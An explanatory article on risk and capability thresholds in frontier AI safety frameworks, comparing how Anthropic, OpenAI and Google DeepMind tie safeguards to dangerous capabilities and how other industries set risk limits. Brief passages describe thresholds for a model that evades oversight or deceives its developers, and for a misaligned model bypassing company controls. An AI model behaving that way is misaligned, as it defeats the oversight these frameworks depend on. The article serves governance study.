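# Risk thresholds tied to committed responses in frontier AI safety frameworks

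## What it means to tie a response to a threshold

In a frontier safety framework, a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks from them. Many frameworks include thresholds, which are levels of ability or danger, defined in advance, that call for action. For example, a company might write that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, then it will hold the model back until stronger protections are in place. This kind of promise is an if-then commitment, and the promised action is the committed response.

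METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. The dangers that recur most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers have little accident history to go on, because most of the harms they fear have not yet happened. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, makes this the main argument for the if-then form. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that a concrete trigger spares developers from paying for safeguards too early and from lacking them when a dangerous ability arrives.

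### One example in six steps

Setting a threshold begins with a threat scenario, an account of who might do harm and how a model would help them. For biological weapons, Meta described small cells of people with low or moderate skill who gain enough scientific and practical ability to carry out complex biological work. Such a scenario is useful because it shows what the attackers lack. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifies the minimum set of abilities the model would need along each one. It calls the resulting thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

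OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In the wording that METR reproduces, a model reaches High for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that only help beyond what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021 counts. This extra help is called the model's uplift. Repeating a textbook gives almost no uplift, but working out why a novice's experiment keeps failing may give a lot.

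The developer then runs capability evaluations to find out whether its model has reached that level. In an uplift trial, testers compare how far one group of novices gets on a task with the model and how far another gets without it. Anthropic, another leading developer, ran trials with novices on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. It also tested whether the model could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Testers must work to draw out the model's full ability through tools, prompting or further training. Without this effort, called elicitation, a model can look safer than it is. Some developers also set an alert threshold, a test score somewhat below the dangerous level, to give themselves time to prepare before a model reaches that level.

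Somebody has to decide what a model's test score means. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The evidence is often unclear. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers who added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In practice, a commitment to act if a model can do X has often taken effect when the developer could not show that the model can't.

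Once the developer decides that its model is at High, it must carry out the response. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it deploys such a model, and security controls during development. For the biological case, a developer might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers for dangerous material, and vet people who want access for legitimate research. It would also guard the model's weights, the numerical parameters that hold what the model has learned, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters.

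The last step is to check the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Red-teamers, people who try to make a system fail, test whether a determined novice could still get the help. The developer may present its conclusion as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The Frontier Model Forum treats this check as a second threshold. A model that has crossed the capability threshold must still meet a standard of acceptable risk before the developer releases it or trains it further.

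When a model crosses a threshold, the company usually has to take further precautions, although people often assume that it has to stop. The model in this example keeps its dangerous ability, and the company may release it if the safeguards hold. The decision therefore depends on a final judgement about the safeguards, which OpenAI's standard requires to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders have no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

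### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a set amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs and California's SB 53 uses 10^26, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026). Lawmakers use these thresholds to pick out the models that deserve closer attention. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, without testing the model.

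Compute is an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can be more dangerous, but neither relationship is close. Two models trained with the same number of FLOPs would pose different biological risks if one developer used data full of virology and the other removed the most hazardous biology from its data. Bengio and colleagues add that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. One of these is to let the model do more computation each time it answers, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

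Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere sells AI models and has an interest in how widely compute-based rules apply, but most of the independent experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. The experts disagreed about how useful compute thresholds are. Some valued them because outsiders can verify them, while others thought developers could game them.

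A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's High level for biology, is based on what the model can do. This is closer to the risk of harm, but it still leaves out how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

Those quantities are the substance of a risk threshold, which sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one route of attack as

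E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the value of this product with the model minus its value without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, that a success kills 10,000 people, and that a model raises the chance of success from one in a thousand to one in two hundred. Expected deaths rise from 100 a year to 500, so the model adds 400. A risk threshold would state how large that addition may be.

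Nobody knows the real risk numbers. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a figure. This is largely why developers rely on capability thresholds, which they can at least test. In practice, a single threshold can combine capability and risk. Google DeepMind's level for biological and similar weapons refers both to uplift for actors with low to medium resources, which concerns capability, and to the resulting additional expected harm "at severe scale", which concerns risk.

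Any statement about added harm needs a baseline, and developers have chosen different ones. OpenAI defines its High level for biology relative to the tools of 2021. Microsoft compares a model with the tools and information available now, including other companies' models. This measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. The Frontier Model Forum sees drawbacks to both fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. With a moving baseline, each new model may add only a little risk beyond the last, so the total can rise substantially without any single model crossing a threshold.

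### What the threshold restricts

"We will not proceed" can refer to further training, use inside the company, release to outsiders, or publication of the weights. At High, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against misuse before deployment. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

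Developers differ on whether they set conditions for halting deployment, development or both. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi.

A company's staff may use a new model long before customers do, which is easy to overlook because the model is not yet on sale. If the feared ability is to speed up AI research, the model can exercise it fully through internal use alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on their safety practices, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than afterwards.

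How a company releases a model also changes the risk. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier, which they set at 1 for a public API that lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The multiplier is below 1 when only vetted users have access, and it can be above 1 for open weights, which anyone can download. In the invented example, a multiplier of 0.2 for vetted access would reduce the 400 extra deaths to 80, and a multiplier of 3 for open weights would raise them to 1,200. The multipliers that Anterola and colleagues use for cyber risk are illustrative assumptions, so the direction of the change in risk is more reliable than its size.

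A developer can pause a training run, withdraw a model from its staff or shut down an API, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Those people can also strip out the safeguards. A residual-risk check that relies on filters and account bans is therefore a poor guide to the risk of releasing the same model's weights.

### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

In 2023, METR introduced the idea of policies that tie responses to risk thresholds. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September of that year. It matched levels of capability to graded sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The dates come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected the public versions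 of these documents. Companies revise them often, and Anthropic's policy had reached its ninth version by July 2026.

Four days after Google DeepMind's publication, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised to explain how it chose the thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which its models would pose intolerable risk.

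The text lets companies define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment setting, but says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Companies are to develop and deploy further only if they themselves judge that residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

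At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Some duties concerning safety frameworks have since become law in the European Union and California.

Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. As of September 2026, Zhu counts twelve developers with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same twelve in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had signed at Seoul.

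### Four views of how to use thresholds

One view is that developers should fix both the thresholds and the responses before a dangerous model exists, because a company under commercial pressure will find reasons to relax whatever it has left open. Another is that developers should first decide how much risk of harm is tolerable, then work out which capabilities and safeguards would keep a model within that limit. Others argue that tests and threat models are too immature for fixed triggers, and that a developer should weigh all the evidence on each model and publish its reasoning for others to criticise. Those who want common thresholds, set by agreement or by law, argue that one company's restraint achieves little while its competitors carry on.

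Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can inform. Can anyone word a threshold precisely enough that two assessors would agree on whether a model had crossed it? Can tests show that it has? Does a developer know enough in advance to name the right response? Do companies carry out that response when it means giving up a release?

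## The case for fixing levels and responses in advance

The argument for deciding early comes mostly from people who helped shape the first policies. METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week after Anthropic released its policy. A responsible scaling policy is a safety framework built on if-then commitments about when to stop deploying models or scaling them up. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, developed it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) and *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, made the strongest claim for it in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). All three wanted regulation to follow the voluntary policies.

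### A promise that people with different forecasts can share

Someone who expects a model to be able to guide a biological attack within two years wants strong safeguards now, but someone who expects this in thirty years, or never, regards those safeguards as waste. Both can accept the rule "if a model can do this, it must have these protections" without changing their forecasts. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky predicts that the worried person will expect the rule to bring important protections soon, while the sceptic will expect it to bring little beyond testing.

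A sceptic can agree to a conditional promise because they expect it to cost much less than an unconditional rule. Suppose, for illustration, that testing costs a developer $10 million and the safeguards cost $500 million. A sceptic who puts the chance of a dangerous model at 2 per cent expects the promise to cost $20 million, which is the cost of the tests plus 2 per cent of the cost of the safeguards. Someone who puts the chance at 80 per cent expects it to cost $410 million and thinks that is worth paying. An unconditional rule would cost $500 million for safeguards whoever was right.

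METR adds the condition that the evaluations must be accurate enough. People who agree on the rule may still disagree about whether a particular model has triggered it, and they can then carry on their earlier dispute about risk as a dispute about test results.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives some idea of the work that a conditional promise postpones. The company expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees working on security and related tasks to protect its model weights at the level called ASL-3. Hubinger also sees a political advantage in postponement, because companies and governments give up possible future value more readily than value they already have. The strictest conditions apply to models that nobody has built yet, so a company can accept them without withdrawing a product. But that advantage disappears once the dangerous model exists and the company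 would lose something by keeping its promise.

### Deciding before there is a launch to protect

Suppose a test gives an ambiguous result a week before a release that the company has promised to customers. Staff who want the release to go ahead can find reasons to read the result favourably, such as that the novices in the trial were unusually able or that the laboratory task was easier than a real attack. A team that decides a year earlier what counts as crossing the threshold, and what must follow, has no release depending on its decision. If the team writes the rule down, staff deciding on the launch have to apply it or change it.

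Setting a threshold early achieves little if the company can quietly rewrite it in the week of a launch. METR therefore asks for procedures that prevent rushed or opaque changes, and ways for outsiders to criticise the policy.

The promise is hardest to keep when a developer has competitors. If one developer stops and a less careful one carries on, the pause may achieve little or even make matters worse. METR would let a developer continue in some such cases, once it has tried other ways of preventing the danger, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using this exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky also accepts an escape clause for early voluntary commitments. Such a clause lets a company end its restraint but requires it to do so openly.

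Supporters have differed over how firm the promise should be. Anthropic's first policy ruled out using other developers' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Its second policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk. Later comments on Hubinger's post quote both passages, along with a podcast in which Karnofsky denied that these policies were ever meant as promises to pause regardless of what other developers did. One commenter concluded that Hubinger's title was wrong about voluntary policies but could be roughly right about policies enforced by international regulation.

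Publishing the rule also lets outsiders check whether a company follows it. They can ask whether the company ran the tests, what the results were and whether it installed the safeguards it had named. They could not check a general promise to be careful in this way. The forum post *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* welcomes METR's proposal partly because commitments help people outside a company predict its conduct. Hubinger expected governments to find it easier to regulate once most developers had adopted a standard and a few were ignoring it. METR likewise saw the voluntary policies as practice for later rules, with outside groups comparing the policies and finding their weak points.

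### Time to build the safeguards

A developer cannot put some safeguards in place at short notice. Karnofsky gives three examples: stopping determined users from extracting dangerous help, protecting weights from capable thieves, and gaining assurance that a model will not seek power against its developers' wishes. If the developer starts work only when a dangerous model appears, it will have a model that it can neither release nor store safely.

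Naming the response early gives a company's staff a deadline. A company that expects a dangerous capability in three years can work backwards to determine the people and research it will need. Anthropic reported that several teams, including security and red-teaming, had to greatly increase their hiring to have a reasonable chance of putting its ASL-3 measures in place on time. The people who design evaluations also know which capability their tests must detect.

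Hubinger used this in an argument about pausing AI development. He thought that campaigners for a pause had usually not specified what would end it, and that governments and companies did not know how to act on such a vague demand. Under a responsible scaling policy, a company stops at a stated capability and resumes when it meets a stated standard of safety. One commenter defended the demand for a six-month pause, saying it was already specific, and Hubinger asked what would happen when the six months were over.

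Hubinger admitted that nobody yet knew how to write the standard for models that might be able to take control from people. He wanted companies to leave that part of the policy explicitly blank and to stop at the threshold until researchers could fill it in. Researchers would first have to understand a model's internal workings well enough to rule out that it was deceiving them. A company that reached the threshold before then would have to move effort from scaling to that research. This approach extends if-then commitments to dangers for which no safeguard exists, but it also makes the commitments much harder to keep.

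### Karnofsky's conditions for a good tripwire

Karnofsky uses "tripwire" to mean a capability threshold that triggers demanding safeguards. Companies had published their tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them, so he proposed five conditions for a good one. His example is a model that can advise someone with a college education, but no deep expertise, on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The model crosses this tripwire if its advice is as effective as a human expert's and gives that person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he suggests that such a person might have $50,000, six months and a chance of success above 10 per cent.

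A tripwire needs a plausible threat model, an account of how the capability would add to the risks society already faces. For example, few people have the expertise to make biological weapons, and few of those want to use them. A model that could stand in for an expert would give the missing knowledge to anyone with access to it. Karnofsky notes that the danger also depends on factors outside the model. Tighter control of DNA synthesis, for instance, might prevent even someone with good advice from making a weapon.

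Karnofsky also requires that the safeguards be hard to build. If a simple filter removed the danger, the developer could install it without waiting for a threshold. The weapons example meets this condition because the developer would need both secure storage for the weights and reliable resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. He thought that each might need a breakthrough.

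The possible damage must be very high. Karnofsky looked for threats with a non-trivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. COVID-19 cost trillions in lost output, so a weapon that started a pandemic could far exceed both figures. In principle, the safeguards should also prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the benefits lost through delay. If a model added a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, expected damage would rise by $1 billion a year, and safeguards that removed half of that increase would be worth up to $500 million a year. Those odds are invented, and Karnofsky accepts that any real estimate will rely heavily on judgement. Fraud might not meet the damage condition, because banks might respond to early cases by improving their detection before the losses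 became enormous.

The description must also specify what to test. Karnofsky asks for a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For the weapons example, this would be an uplift trial whose laboratory tasks are as difficult as the real ones but use a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between people. Tests that are easier to run can then cover skills a model would need to pass the limit eval, so failing one is evidence that the model lacks the full capability. If the model does well on the limit eval, no practical test remains that could offer reassurance, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the capability is real.

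Finally, the capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon. Karnofsky mostly considered abilities that some people already have and that a remote worker could use through a computer. Giving expert advice fits that description. In 2024, the year before several developers added their precautionary safeguards, he judged that the best models were probably not yet capable enough.

### How Anthropic attached safeguards to thresholds

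Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that perhaps the most notable part of its first policy was the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety measures fell behind. By version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic had separated the capability thresholds that trigger a response from the safeguards they require. It grouped the safeguards into two standards, one for safe deployment and one for security, and each threshold required one or both.

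| Capability threshold in version 2.2 | Committed response |
|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
| Substantial help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | ASL-4 deployment and security standards expected, with details to follow |
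| Full automation of the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security standard and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | At least the ASL-4 security standard, with a written case expected |

Anthropic first ran a quick check for whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested fully. A model met this standard if its performance on relevant tasks had improved as much as it would have from a fourfold increase in training compute, or if six months of improvements in techniques such as prompting and further training had accumulated. Anthropic then mapped the likely threats, tested versions of the model without its usual refusals, and forecast how far the results might rise before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided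 whether the evidence put the model far enough below the threshold.

If it did not, Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model did not need ASL-4. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps only rarely.

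Anthropic's promise to pause training was narrow. It applied if a model in training became at least as capable as one that already required ASL-3 security and the company had not yet met that standard. Once it met the standard, Anthropic could continue training even if it was not ready to release the model. It has since replaced this scheme with one that relies more on judgement.

### How OpenAI separated release from development

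In its 2023 framework, OpenAI scored a model's risk after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if that score was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if the score was "high" or below. Under version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI uses High and Critical to rate the capability itself and judges the safeguards separately.

OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five conditions, some of them close to Karnofsky's. The danger must have a plausible route to severe harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be impossible with earlier tools, and either immediate or irreparable. OpenAI found that three areas met these conditions: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

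The process starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper study. If the model reaches the High threshold, the group then examines a second report, on the safeguards, and can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose changes.

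OpenAI's response at the High level depends on the type of danger. For cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse. It also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, because a model with strong hacking skills might bypass the company's own controls. For self-improvement, the specific guideline covers only security.

In all three areas, the table of thresholds requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is in effect Hubinger's blank entry, because the company must stay stopped until it supplies the missing answer. OpenAI expected to specify those safeguards before any model reached Critical. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach that level, as Lena Park reported for the news site Forkast.

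OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

### How Google DeepMind uses warnings and lower levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets an alert threshold slightly before each Critical Capability Level (CCL). When a model reaches the threshold, staff know that it may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. They then estimate how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If they judge that the risk is acceptable and the CCL still distant, they may move the alert threshold instead. According to Google's statement in ConductAtlas's *Gemini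 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, and Google continued to apply safeguards in that area.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark the points at which a model could contribute to significant but not severe harm. Alert thresholds, by contrast, give early notice of severe harm. The company has defined one TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers a model that can learn about its own deployment and evade basic oversight well enough that staff cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

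When a model reaches a TCL, Google DeepMind assesses the residual risk and applies safeguards in proportion. It also requires a safety case for a CCL, but not for a TCL. For the TCL on evading oversight, staff also examine risky uses inside the company, such as automating AI research, and may monitor the model's written reasoning. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google assessed its model against TCLs for weapons and loss of control.

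Google DeepMind leaves more of the response open than Anthropic did. In 2024 Karnofsky observed that the company had not assigned specific safeguards to each level, though it intended to. The 2026 version of its framework recommends a level of security for each CCL, but staff may accept a lower one if, for example, it matches what other developers apply to similar models. They may choose the specific safeguards when a model reaches the CCL. The requirement to show that safeguards against misuse are adequate applies only before external release. Fixing the procedure rather than the safeguards lets the company use newer safeguards, but it also leaves more for people to decide when a release is close.

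### Whether a threshold makes everything below it seem safe

One commenter told Hubinger that these policies "bake in (and legitimise)" the assumption that scaling poses trivial risk until a test is triggered. The frameworks partly support this worry. Google DeepMind deems a model acceptable for further development and deployment if its assessment finds that the model has not reached any CCL or TCL. In its original text, preserved in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*, METR hoped that policies would not "prevent development when it's safe". Its edited version of October 2023 omits that phrase.

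Supporters of these policies can accept that a model below a threshold may still be dangerous. Karnofsky wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that it was hard to rule out danger from even a modest scale-up, and that decades of pauses and small steps might be right. As a practical measure, he proposes a safety margin, so that the response begins when tests show that a dangerous capability is near. Anthropic went further and required itself to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI treats the best performance it can get from a model in testing as a lower bound on what people may later achieve with it.

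These replies work best when the developer has named the danger but is unsure how close its model has come, and they help less with a danger that nobody has listed. Hubinger thought that most dangerous capabilities would rise together, so tests for a few would warn of the rest, and he doubted that the next generation of models posed a substantial risk of human extinction. His critic shared that intuition but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. A 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a population of about eight billion.

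Karnofsky concedes that developers will miss some risks, but adds that many threats call for the same safeguards, such as securing model weights. A threshold for biological weapons could therefore trigger safeguards that also protect against an unforeseen danger, provided the model crossed the threshold before that danger arose. He excludes harms that build up through many small incidents, because he thinks people may handle these better by reacting as they notice them than by committing to a response in advance.

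## The case for starting from a limit on risk

Whoever sets a capability threshold has to choose a point on a scale of ability. METR's 2023 proposal gave the example of a model that could help most people with a life sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as effectively as specialists with PhDs could without AI. Siméon Campos, who was then working on AI standards, asked whether it would be fine if only 10 per cent of those people could do so. He argued that nobody could answer, because METR had not stated how large a risk of mass death was acceptable.

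Campos posted this criticism as simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, five weeks after Anthropic published its first policy. Under standard risk management, an organisation begins by setting the highest probability it will accept for a harm of a given severity. One of his examples is a 0.1 per cent chance of killing more than 1 per cent of humanity. The organisation then searches systematically for threats, estimates the risk from each, and changes its system until the risk falls within the limit. Capability evaluations can help monitor risks the organisation has already identified, but Campos objected to using them in place of risk estimates.

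He also objected to words such as "unlikely", which Anthropic had used to describe the chance that a model at ASL-3 could survive outside the company's control. For a catastrophe, it matters a great deal whether "unlikely" means one in ten or one in a thousand. If the event happens, outsiders cannot tell whether the company assessed the risk badly or was unlucky. A number would let outsiders dispute the estimate beforehand, though it would not remove that problem, since one-in-a-thousand events do happen.

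Campos asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported answers above 1 per cent and up to 5 per cent. This was an informal poll of people he knew, so it is weak evidence about the real risk. He wanted an independent panel to make proper estimates, first of the chance that particular states would steal such a model, and then of the chance that someone would use the stolen copy to build a weapon.

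Hubinger replied in a comment that he agreed the policies were insufficient, but he disagreed with Campos about the politics. He expected that writing the policies into law would make stronger regulation easier to pass later, while Campos thought governments had too little time to revise a weak first version. Hubinger did not answer Campos's point about where the thresholds came from.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a limit

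Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, make a more moderate version of the argument in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They recommend that a company define a limit on risk and use it to help set its capability thresholds. The company would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model, because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

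A risk model connects a limit on risk to a capability threshold by mapping the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm. Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.01 percentage point rise in the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Its staff would trace how a model could contribute to such an attack, estimate how the chance rises as the model becomes more helpful to attackers, and find the level of help at which the rise reaches the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. If stronger safeguards would keep the rise below the limit, they become the committed response.

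A limit on risk lets a company measure different dangers in the same unit. If the company sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately, it may accept a hundred times more expected harm from one than from the other without noticing. A limit in expected deaths or dollars would expose the difference. The company could also choose new safeguards as they appear, as long as the risk stays below the limit.

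The method can make a threshold looser as well as stricter. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies seem to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and less on how likely that harm is. If few attackers could access the model, or if society has good defences, a threshold that ignores likelihood may be too restrictive.

Anyone setting a risk limit has to decide what it covers before choosing a number. The US space industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. A developer that divided its biological risk into ten scenarios and allowed each one the full limit would accept ten times as much risk. The period the limit covers matters too. A twelve-month limit fits a company's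 business cycle but would miss a weapons project that took several years.

Koessler and colleagues do not want the limit alone to determine decisions while risk estimates remain so unreliable. If estimated risk exceeds the limit, staff might have to notify the board or a regulator, or bring in outside evaluators. A company might keep a capability threshold that its own estimate suggests is too lax, if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This makes the proposal easier to adopt, but it also leaves companies some of the discretion that Campos wanted to remove. *Responsible Scaling*, a review of Anthropic's first policy by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is closer to Campos's position, and its main recommendations included verifiable risk thresholds.

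### How regulators limit risk in other industries

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how a figure of this size arises. The overall aim is fewer than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may use up only a hundredth of the total:

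10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The limit on each failure therefore follows from a limit on harm, as Campos and Koessler would like for AI. But American aviation rules do not apply this method everywhere. The Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes exceptions for equipment such as emergency exits. The agency cannot determine the probability of an evacuation because too many factors can lead to one, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. These requirements resemble a capability threshold with a fixed safeguard.

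American nuclear regulators worked for decades without a stated limit on risk. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how they once required designs that could contain assumed severe accidents but did not address how safe was safe enough. The first method for estimating the safety of the common type of reactor appeared in 1975. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the commission's advisory committee proposed trial goals, each with a limit that a plant must not exceed and a lower level that it should aim for.

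The committee proposed a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years. In a fleet of 100 reactors, that would allow one a century on average. It thought nobody could convincingly demonstrate a much lower frequency, partly because of sabotage and earthquakes, so it added a separate limit on large releases of radiation after a melt. For cancer deaths, it compared nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For the same amount of electricity from a nuclear plant, the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

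The figure of one in 10,000 remained a goal for damage to a reactor's core. According to Campos, the best operating plants achieve about one in a million. Yet an NRC policy paper states that the commission's safety goals are for general use and "not to make specific licensing decisions". The NRC, the regulator that did the most to develop such goals, thus used them to shape its requirements, much as Koessler and colleagues suggest.

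Britain divides risk into bands. In its nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 a year from a plant is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding protections until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An operator with a risk of one in 50,000 is therefore within the limit but must still consider further protections. Critics call the rule vague, and some think it encourages excessive caution.

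Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Dutch nuclear rules make the limit a hundred times stricter when the number of deaths rises tenfold. The yearly limit is one in 100,000 for an accident with ten deaths and one in 10 million for an accident with 100 deaths.

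AI developers can borrow the structure of these rules more easily than the numbers. Campos points out that nuclear engineers began estimating risk when they had few serious accidents to learn from, so a short accident record is not a good reason to avoid trying. But those engineers could build up an estimate from parts such as pumps and valves, whose failure rates they could measure. AI misuse depends most on a person who chooses a target and changes tactics when something fails, so the closer comparison is sabotage, which the nuclear committee found hard to quantify.

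### What developers have adopted

Few developers have stated a usable limit on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The researchers worked at SaferAI, Campos's organisation, and took their standard from earlier work he led. The grades show how rarely companies use his approach, but a company that rejects his view of risk management would not accept them as a measure of safety.

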